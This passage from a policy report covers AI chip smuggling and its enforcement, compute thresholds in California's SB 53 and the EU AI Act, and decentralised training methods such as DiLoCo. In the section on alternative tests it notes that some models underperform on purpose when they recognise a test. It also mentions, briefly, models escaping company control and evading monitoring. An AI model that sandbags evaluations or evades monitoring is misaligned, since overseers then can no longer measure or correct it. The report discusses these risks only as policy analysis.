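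| Greg Lui, owner of EarthMade Computer, California | More than $300 million (alleged) | Conspiracy to break export controls, smuggling, conspiracy to launder money | Arrested 1 October 2026 |
| Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | Smuggling and unlawful exports | Pleaded guilty October 2025 |
| Two people behind ALX Solutions, California | Tens of millions of dollars (alleged) | Breaking export controls | Charged August 2025 |
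| Four people linked to Janford Realtor, Florida | About $4 million (alleged) | Conspiracy to break export controls, smuggling, money laundering | Charged November 2025 |

The Supermicro indictment is the largest, but the amount that reached China is less certain than the headline figure. Prosecutors say specifically that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025, and that an intermediary sent on most of the rest. Epoch AI notes that BIS had put a hold on shipments to that intermediary long before the case became public.

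The Lui case also took a long time to surface. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) quotes an FBI official as saying that Lui allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that the alleged exports took place in 2023 and 2024, and that his company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping firms in ten months of 2024. A grand jury didn't indict him until September 2026, so the buyers will have had the servers for years before any conviction. The maximum sentence is 20 years for each of the conspiracy charges and 10 years for smuggling.

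American prosecutors can't do much about people who stay abroad, so they need help from other governments. CNAS notes that Singapore arrested three people and charged them with fraud over servers worth $390 million. A government can therefore help by enforcing its own laws against lying to suppliers, without adopting the American controls.

The maximum civil fine is normally twice the value of the transaction. That is high compared with other AI rules, but by the simple deterrence formula it may still be too low. Epoch AI lists one broker who reportedly bought about $50 million of chips and resold them for $103 million. A fine of twice the purchase price, $100 million, would deter that deal only if the broker had more than a 53% chance of paying it. Another broker reportedly bought $180 million of chips and resold them for $230 million, and a 14% chance of paying twice the purchase price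 would be enough to deter that deal. If only a quarter of diversion is detected, and even fewer cases end in a collected fine, the first deal looks worth the risk.

The threat of prison helps deter people the United States can arrest, but it does little to deter a broker in Shenzhen. A front company can also close before it pays a fine.

### A small bureau with a large job

BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025, of which CNAS attributes about $55 million to export enforcement. The enforcement portion is about 2% of the value of the servers in the Supermicro indictment. CNAS estimates that smugglers made $140 million in profit from three reported deals. The White House requested $313 million for BIS for 2026, and Congress approved a smaller increase.

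The bureau employed fewer than 600 people in 2024. Besides chips, they handle controls on machine tools, aircraft parts and much else, including the restrictions imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine. In 2024 a single officer stationed abroad covered Southeast Asia and Australia, the region through which much of the suspected diversion passed.

More inspectors would raise the detection rate, and this is one of the few areas of AI enforcement where penalties could cover most of their cost. CNAS calculates that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have brought a penalty of more than $200 million, which exceeds the bureau's annual budget. However, the government would have to collect that money, and the companies in most of the known cases are small.

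### Checking where a chip is

Officials could rely less on visits if chips could prove their own location. The method uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the computer measures how long the reply takes. If the round trip takes time t, the distance d to the chip satisfies

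d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. Suppose a computer in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip is not in mainland China.

Network delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a congested connection can raise a false alarm but can't make a distant chip pass as nearby. The check also depends on the key staying secret. A chip that stops replying could be in China, switched off or broken, but BIS would at least know which server to ask about and who had bought it.

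The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The draft allows facility inspections, company statements, or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These options differ greatly in strength, because a company's statement adds little if the company is the smuggler.

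Nvidia has publicly argued that built-in controls such as a remote "kill switch" would give hackers a way in and make foreign customers distrust American chips. The worry about customers has some basis, since Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking features in the H20. The security objection is stronger against a switch that disables chips than against a check that only verifies their location.

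The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that "of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

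The company has since moved some way towards the bill. For years Huang said he was certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. On 3 December he told senators that he believed smuggling was taking place. Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. Huang conceded that some customers and countries might not accept it. Nvidia can relax this requirement whenever it likes, which is a good argument for putting it in a statute.

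### Rewards and wider licensing

Paid informants can reveal diversions that inspectors would miss. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected because of their information. On a $200 million fine, that is $20 million to $60 million, which could give an accomplice a reason to come forward. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The House has not passed it and has only until early January to do so.

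It is modelled on a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. CNAS calculates that tips to that programme have led to penalties of $7 billion to $22 billion since 2011. Informants may earn less from reporting chip smuggling, because a front company often has no assets to pay a fine. The bill also provides no new money beyond the fines themselves, so the same small staff would have to meet the 60-day deadline at first.

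Wider licensing would let officials refuse a risky sale before the chips leave. The AI Overwatch Act, which Faisal calls the centrepiece of the current package, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also cover remote access to chips in foreign data centres. A third bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict the machines that make chips and give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules.

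Requiring more licences would create more work for BIS and longer delays for honest buyers. CNAS proposes a less burdensome rule that would require companies to notify BIS whenever they export, re-export or transfer a controlled chip. Officials would then have a record of each lawful owner and could start investigating where the record has a gap.

The AI Overwatch Act entered the Senate's annual defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing denounced the plan to include all three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval congressional leaders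 needed before adding them to the final defence package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act has a good chance of becoming law, but neither chamber had voted on the final text by 5 December.

A similar measure failed at the same stage a year earlier. Nvidia lobbied with White House support to remove it, and the measure's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, told Huang at the hearing that the company had spent $5 million fighting it. Huang argues that older American chips should be free to compete abroad if the government permits the sales. His side also makes the serious point that a ban gives Chinese customers a reason to buy from Huawei and helps it improve.

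### Leaks and limits

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggling raised China's supply of AI compute by about half over what it made or bought lawfully, which makes it hard to call enforcement effective. The controls have also failed to keep Chinese developers far behind, since their best models trail the leading American ones by months. Policy changes can make smuggling worse. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips during the three months in 2025 when the United States blocked H20 sales to China.

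The effect of export controls should be judged against what China would have bought without them. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and other restricted destinations had usually accounted for 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept a fifth of the world's AI compute, it would have had more than 4 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It had about 2 million, including smuggled chips. The comparison is crude because American companies might have outspent Chinese ones anyway, and Beijing's own limits on purchases account for part of the recent gap.

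Epoch AI's import data suggest that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, partly because American controls restrict its access to foreign manufacturing equipment and memory. Chinese developers buy smuggled chips even though they often cost one and a half to two times the normal price, which suggests that the developers can't easily get enough chips in other ways.

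Many chips seem to get past the export controls, but the controls still seem to limit how many China gets in total. That limit matters in a race between countries but is less useful for stopping a particular developer. Smugglers have probably delivered several times the number of chips needed for a month-long training run at SB 53's compute threshold. Brokers usually sell them in batches of hundreds or a few thousand, so assembling a large cluster would be slow, expensive and conspicuous. A rich company with official support could probably do it, and once the chips were running, the American licence rules would give the US government no control over what the company trained.

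## Compute thresholds and the developers they miss

A law on frontier AI has to specify which developers it covers, and most such laws do this by training compute. Legislators worry about dangerous capabilities, which nobody can measure until a model exists. But a developer has to reserve chips before a large training run, so it knows beforehand roughly how much compute it will use and can tell whether the law will apply. A high enough threshold also leaves out nearly every university, start-up and ordinary business without officials having to examine them.

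According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, California officials advising on updates to SB 53's definitions must consider whether developers can tell early that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute is hard to verify. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that American, British and EU rules have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

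### Working out the total

For a model with 300 billion parameters (N) and 20 trillion training tokens (D), the 6 × N × D rule of thumb gives

C = 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's of 10²⁶, so EU law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, while California law does not treat it as a frontier model.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N should include only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly put the model well above the threshold.

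Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the results, adds to the total. Generating each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes another six. If the 300-billion-parameter model generated and learned from 5 trillion tokens of attempts, it would need another 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Both laws count this later training. SB 53 includes any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The AI Act counts work meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. But in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn that technical ambiguities in the accounting create loopholes. They also want accounting rules that don't discourage developers from reducing risks. If safety training counts towards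 the total, for example, a developer just below the threshold has a reason to do less of it.

### How a fixed line ages

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less training compute, a process that Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls software progress. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁶ / 6ᵗ after t years:

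| Time | Compute for the same capability | Above California's line? | Above the EU's line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ FLOP | On the line | Yes |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No | Yes |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |

After about 15 months, a model with this capability could stay below the EU's compute threshold. To keep covering such a model, California would have to divide its own threshold by six every year.

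The true rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, suggests a much higher figure for developers matching a capability that someone else has already reached. A critic replied that the result depends mainly on a few models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. That is a good objection to using the figure to measure progress at the best laboratories. But a regulator also needs to know how much less compute others need to catch up, and the reduction is especially large when the leader was inefficient.

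DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Meta had released the Llama model, which was well above the EU's compute threshold, only five months earlier. Epoch AI adds that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale, so the richest developers benefit from them too. Efficiency gains therefore don't necessarily let small labs catch up with the frontier, but they do let them reach frontier capabilities from a year or two earlier.

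More models exceed compute thresholds as companies spend more on training. Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had passed 10²⁶ FLOP when President Biden's 2023 order adopted that figure. Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Raising the threshold would keep the number of regulated models small, but it would also exempt more models with the capabilities that first worried legislators.

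### Anthropic's disclosure

California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP already seems out of date. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that. He adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Anthropic has clarified that its figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on LessWrong.

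Anthropic probably remains covered by SB 53, because a developer needs only one model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who commented on the LessWrong post, thinks the largest Claude models probably exceed it. But the law's duties to publish a report at release and to tell the state about critical incidents apply only to models above the threshold. Anthropic could therefore release a model below it, even one of the most capable in the world, without having to publish a report. If that model escaped the company's control, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to report that either. Anthropic may well publish the information anyway as a voluntary commitment. New York and Illinois use the same threshold as California, as does a bipartisan draft bill in the US House of Representatives, according to Maldonado.

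The EU's lower threshold still covers a model trained with, for example, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically. If the EU raised it now, the presumption of systemic risk would no longer cover most of the Claude models released in 2026.

Kaplan's figures are also relevant to a dispute over a proposed federal safety law with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. On 30 November, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued that it would burden smaller developers and help richer ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported that the threshold is about one-hundredth of the 10²⁷ FLOP associated with leading models. Four days later, Kaplan showed that some frontier models had used less than ten times the proposed threshold.

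But Sacks also has a point about which developers the threshold will cover in a few years. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as writing in October that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, cites a projection that the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run will fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. A 10²⁵ FLOP run would then cost about $3 million, which many start-ups could afford.

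### Who can move the line

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, although the European Parliament or the member states can object. Maldonado notes that the AI Act names improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

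California has a slower process. The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027 and new ones every year after that, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The deadline comes less than a month after Kaplan's disclosure. Only the Legislature can adopt the changes, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The California Assembly's analysis shows that an earlier draft let the attorney general adjust the definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power.

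Legislators had a reasonable argument for keeping the power to change the threshold, since an agency that can set the limits of its own authority might keep expanding it. But passing a bill can take most of a year, and by then the compute needed for a given capability may have fallen severalfold. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) had warned California's advisers that updating mechanisms would probably be dropped from AI bills unless someone pushed for them.

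### Capability that adds little to the count

Many laws rest on the assumption that a model's capabilities come mainly from ever larger runs of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that recent developments have undermined this assumption. Anthropic's figures support this. Its Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on its internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than its o3, but scored 137 on the index, compared with 149 for o3.

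Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning. The compute used for reinforcement learning counts toward the legal thresholds, so heavy use can push a model over one. The thresholds miss cases where a fairly small amount of reinforcement learning makes a model much more capable.

Developers can also train a small model on a larger model's outputs, a process called distillation. Suppose a 300-billion-parameter model writes 1 trillion tokens of training text, using about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A 30-billion-parameter model then trains on this text and 9 trillion other tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even if the law counts both steps, the total is about a quarter of the EU's threshold. The small model will usually be weaker than the large one, but it can inherit much of its behaviour. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed this provision,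 as Maldonado recounts.

The thresholds don't count compute at the time of use, so a model's legal status stays the same however much compute its users use to run it. A model can reason for longer, try a problem many times and keep the best answer, or work through a task as an agent with tools. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that raising the compute limit in its tests changed how difficult a task agents could solve. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that such techniques might let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP match a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶. That model would be far below both thresholds.

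Ansari still considers training thresholds a useful first screen for models that deserve closer attention. Using extra compute when running a model costs money for every task, so a small group may be able to afford a dangerous result once but not to offer it to millions of people. This expense gives some reassurance about ordinary misuse, but less about an attack that only has to succeed once.

### When a modifier becomes responsible

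Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that further trains a published model counts as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the first example, that would be more than 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company can't find out how much compute the original took, the cutoff is instead a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

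This rule spares thousands of businesses that make small changes to a published model, for example to help it answer questions about their products. But removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of its original training compute. A company that did so would stay far below the one-third threshold and would not have the duties of a general-purpose model's provider, although its version could be much more dangerous than the original. Other laws might still apply to what it did with the model.

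SB 53 counts only the compute a company uses itself. The law therefore does not cover a company that uses 10²⁵ FLOP to modify another developer's frontier model, even though the combined total is above the threshold.

### Other ways to choose whom to regulate

Legislators could use several other tests, alone or with compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* described compute as the most attractive measure of a model's cost, but recommended combining it with other measures for most purposes.

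| Test | Who can measure it before harm occurs | Cost to small firms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, before training starts | Very low for firms far below the line | The same capability needs less compute each year |
| Cost of training | The developer and its accountants | Low, mostly record-keeping | Prices fall, and companies can dispute which costs count |
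| Revenue | Auditors and tax authorities | Very low | It misses well-funded companies with few sales |
| Capability tests | The developer or an outside evaluator, once a model exists | High, unless the state pays | Results depend on the testers' skill and budget |
| Size of the company's AI research | The company, its auditors and its cloud providers | Very low | It misses a small firm with one dangerous model |

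A spending test can become outdated just as a compute test can. SB 1047, California's vetoed first attempt, would have covered a new model only if it took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. At the time, the two thresholds covered roughly the same models. But *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* points out that by early 2025, Claude 3.7 had reportedly used just under 10²⁶ FLOP and cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train. A slightly larger model would have exceeded the compute threshold but fallen outside the law because it cost too little. New York also had a $100 million test at first and dropped it in the March amendments.

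Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about. They are harder to use as a legal threshold, because a developer has to test a model properly to find out whether the law requires testing. The results also arrive after at least part of training, when the model may already have caused trouble inside the company. Some models perform worse on purpose when they recognise a test. The EU partly avoids these problems by using compute for its general rule and capability for exceptions.

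OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies pace their work partly by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company can calculate this with little compute before release. But the measure doesn't account for reinforcement learning, and companies calculate it on different texts. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in measured capabilities. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic would rather use tests of a finished model's capabilities and its ability to evade monitoring, along with a measure of how much AI contributes to developing its successors.

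Regulating the company instead of each model could work better for the largest developers. A company with 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ useful operations in a year, even if no single training run exceeds 10²⁶. Much of that capacity may go into experiments that reduce the compute needed for the final run. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a company's total compute is likely to remain a useful measure after the size of its largest run no longer is. The total would have to exclude compute used to serve customers. Otherwise, the law would cover companies that only run other people's models.

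California legislators will soon consider a bill of this kind, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker introduced in early December. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* describes it as aimed at the five fastest-moving labs. The bill would limit the share of compute these labs can devote to self-improving AI, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter. It would place no burden on small labs. But officials would need a defensible way to rank developers, and the sixth-fastest lab might be only weeks behind the fifth.

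### Exempting small developers

The main argument for exempting small developers is that compliance has fixed costs. If writing a safety framework, hiring lawyers and paying for tests cost $1 million a year, that would be 5% of revenue for a company with $20 million in sales, but 0.005% for one with $20 billion. Applying the rules to every developer could protect the largest companies from competition. It would also spread a small regulator's attention across hundreds of developers, most of whose models pose no catastrophic risk. Maldonado calls the burden on such developers a "compliance tax".

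Small developers also tend to reach a capability after the largest ones, which gives governments some time to prepare. If frontier developers disclose what their models can do, officials can learn which capabilities are dangerous and prepare defences before cheaper models have the same capabilities. An exemption for small developers is easier to justify if governments use the time this way.

However, smaller companies may catch up quickly. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a capability that cost $155 million to train would cost about $4.3 million two years later, even with no fall in chip prices. A new company would need considerably more to cover salaries and failed experiments, but many companies with revenue far below SB 53's $500 million threshold could still afford it. A capability dangerous enough to regulate at a large company would still be dangerous at a small one, which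 may also have fewer security staff to protect the model from theft.

California's government now wants some rules to apply to every AI company. In November 2026 it published recommendations for baseline standards set by the state, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If small developers had to pay for that testing themselves, they would face the burden that exemptions are meant to avoid. The state could reduce it by providing a short, free standard test for dangerous capabilities and requiring the full set of precautions only from developers whose models fail. Officials would still have to find developers that never came forward, and a small training run on rented chips is much harder to notice than a new data centre.

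## Decentralised training: when no single company is in charge

Most AI laws place duties on a model's developer. Officials can usually tell who that is, because training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre and a company to run it. Newer methods let computers in different places train one model over ordinary internet connections. If these methods keep improving, a capable model could come from a group with no large data centre to inspect and no obvious person to sue.

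*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that are often confused in policy debates. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates the training of a model across several distant sites. In decentralised training, many parties contribute computers and no central body is in charge.

Large companies already use distributed training. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. The main reason is electricity, since the largest runs draw well over 100 megawatts and may need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* is about distributed training, despite its title. It describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first. For a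 regulator, distributed training mostly means more buildings to inspect, because it can still question, fine or sue the company that coordinates the sites.

### How DiLoCo works

In ordinary training, thousands of chips each work on part of the data and combine their corrections to the model after every step. Links inside a data centre can carry hundreds of gigabits per second, while a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way over home connections would take about 5,000 years, nearly all of it spent waiting for data.

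DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, is a 2023 method that removes most of the waiting. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others. Site r finishes with weights θᵣ.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved, Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ, and sends the result to the others.
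4. The sites average these changes and apply them to the shared model.
5. Every site takes the new weights and starts again.

With R sites, the update in step 4 is

θ_new = θ − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R) / R

where α sets the size of the update. If α is 1, the new weights are simply the average of all the sites' weights.

The sites exchange data once every H steps instead of after every step. DiLoCo showed that H could be as high as 500 with only a small loss of quality. Developers also compress the data. The largest decentralised run so far, Covenant-72B, exchanged data every 30 steps and compressed it 146-fold, which together reduced the amount sent by a factor of about 4,400. With that reduction, Epoch AI's 5,000 years would shrink to about 14 months.

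DiLoCo wastes some compute, because the copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and their average is worse than a single model trained on all the data. According to Epoch AI, moving from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 sites suggests that a decentralised run would need six times as much compute as one in a single data centre to get the same result, although nobody has tried it at that scale.

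### The runs so far

Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, in late 2024. The company chose the contributors, who supplied up to 112 H100 chips at 14 sites. The model scored 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 followed in 2025. While it was still in training, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, counted 18 contributors in America, Australia and northern Europe. Prime Intellect started with an existing model with 32 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to try to improve it, but Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which the result seemed weaker than the original. The company then used conventional, centralised training for INTELLECT-3.

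Nous Research attempted a more ambitious model, the 40-billion-parameter Consilience, on its Psyche network, but the version that outsiders tested did no better than guessing on the MMLU benchmark. The company later trained Hermes 4.3 once on Psyche and once centrally to compare the methods. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the Psyche run, on 24 nodes (participating machines or groups of machines), was stable throughout.

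*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much bigger advance, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the training. At least 70 contributors did, and about 17 took part in an average round. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained on almost twice as much text. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, thought users would have been pleased with it in 2023 or 2024 but might find it "a bit old fashioned" in 2026.

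Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts Covenant's training compute at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The EU's threshold is about 21 times that figure, and California's is about 208 times.

Later projects have set other records without using more compute. In June 2026 a company called Macrocosmos announced Orion-100B, which has 100 billion parameters. Cruz explains in *Orion-100B* that the company stopped the run after about two days to save money, when the model had been trained on only 1.1 billion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, that is about 1/700 of the compute Covenant used. Macrocosmos rented all the chips itself, from five American data centres, so the training was distributed rather than decentralised.

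Pluralis Research's run in July 2026 was smaller but more open. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that 330 contributor nodes, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days. Pluralis split the model into seven stages and gave each machine one, whereas DiLoCo requires every site to hold a whole copy. The run was 63% as efficient as a comparable one on H100 chips in a data centre.

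| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU score | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% | Approved partners |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% | Approved partners |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% | Anyone with at least eight B200 chips |
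| Orion-100B (June 2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | Not reported | Only the company |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Not reported | Anyone the gatekeeping software admitted |

BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described a plan in April for a far larger run, but there is no public sign yet of a finished model.

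### How large these runs could become

Epoch AI found that compute used in decentralised projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doesn't expect this before 2030. It thinks the technical problems are solvable but doubts that these projects can gather enough chips. In late 2025 the largest active network was about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre.

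Volunteers have assembled large networks before. At its peak, Folding@home, which simulates proteins on people's own computers, was fast enough to perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, twice the EU's threshold. The same machines would have performed fewer operations in AI training, which is a different kind of work. Bitcoin's network, which pays its participants, contains about $30 billion of equipment, roughly the price of a gigawatt-scale AI data centre. Epoch AI infers from these precedents that decentralised AI networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

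Recent growth has been slower than 20-fold. Compute rose eightfold between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, a period of about 15 months, which is roughly fivefold a year and no faster than at the frontier. Counting forward from Covenant-72B, the choice of rate makes a large difference:

| Growth in compute | Passes the EU's threshold | Passes California's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold a year | Spring 2027 | End of 2027 |
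| Fivefold a year | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |

The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, so a decentralised model could become dangerous before either date, though probably after frontier companies had reached the same capability.

### Who is legally responsible

A court looking for someone to hold responsible for a decentralised model would have four main candidates, including the issuer of the digital coin that some networks use to pay contributors.

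| Possible defendant | What it controls | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The company that writes the training software | Updates, and usually the choice of model and data | Other people can run the software without its help |
| The coin's issuer | The rules for payment, and sometimes upgrades to the network | It may not know what contributors are training |
| The contributors | Their own computers | Each supplies a small share, often from a different country |
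| The publisher of the weights | The release and its licence | Once the weights are public, anyone can republish them |

The publisher is most clearly responsible under European law, because the AI Act's duties fall on whoever places a model on the market under its own name. A group that released a model anonymously would be much harder to identify, and the Commission would have nobody to send questions to.

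California's SB 53 fits less well, because it has no rule for dividing a joint run's compute among contributors. If 20 contributors equally shared a run at the law's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, each would have used only 5 × 10²⁴. The company that organised the run might still count as the developer, but no decentralised project has anywhere near the revenue that would expose it to penalties. Legislators could fix both problems by counting all the compute in a joint run together and making the organiser responsible regardless of revenue.

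Courts have sometimes treated a loose online group as a single defendant. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, sued Ooki DAO, a trading platform whose founders had transferred control to the holders of its coin. A federal judge accepted that the agency could sue the group as an association, and in June 2023 ordered the group to pay about $640,000 and shut down its website. Nobody had appeared in court to defend it, so the case barely tested the argument. Ooki's members could also vote on how the platform worked, whereas someone who only lends a graphics card to a training run has much less control over the result.

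For now, governments rarely need such theories, because most decentralised projects have a company behind them. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that six start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million, including $50 million for Nous Research and $20 million for Prime Intellect. Both are American companies with investors, staff and bank accounts. Covenant AI wrote the software for Covenant-72B and published the weights, and its staff signed the technical report.

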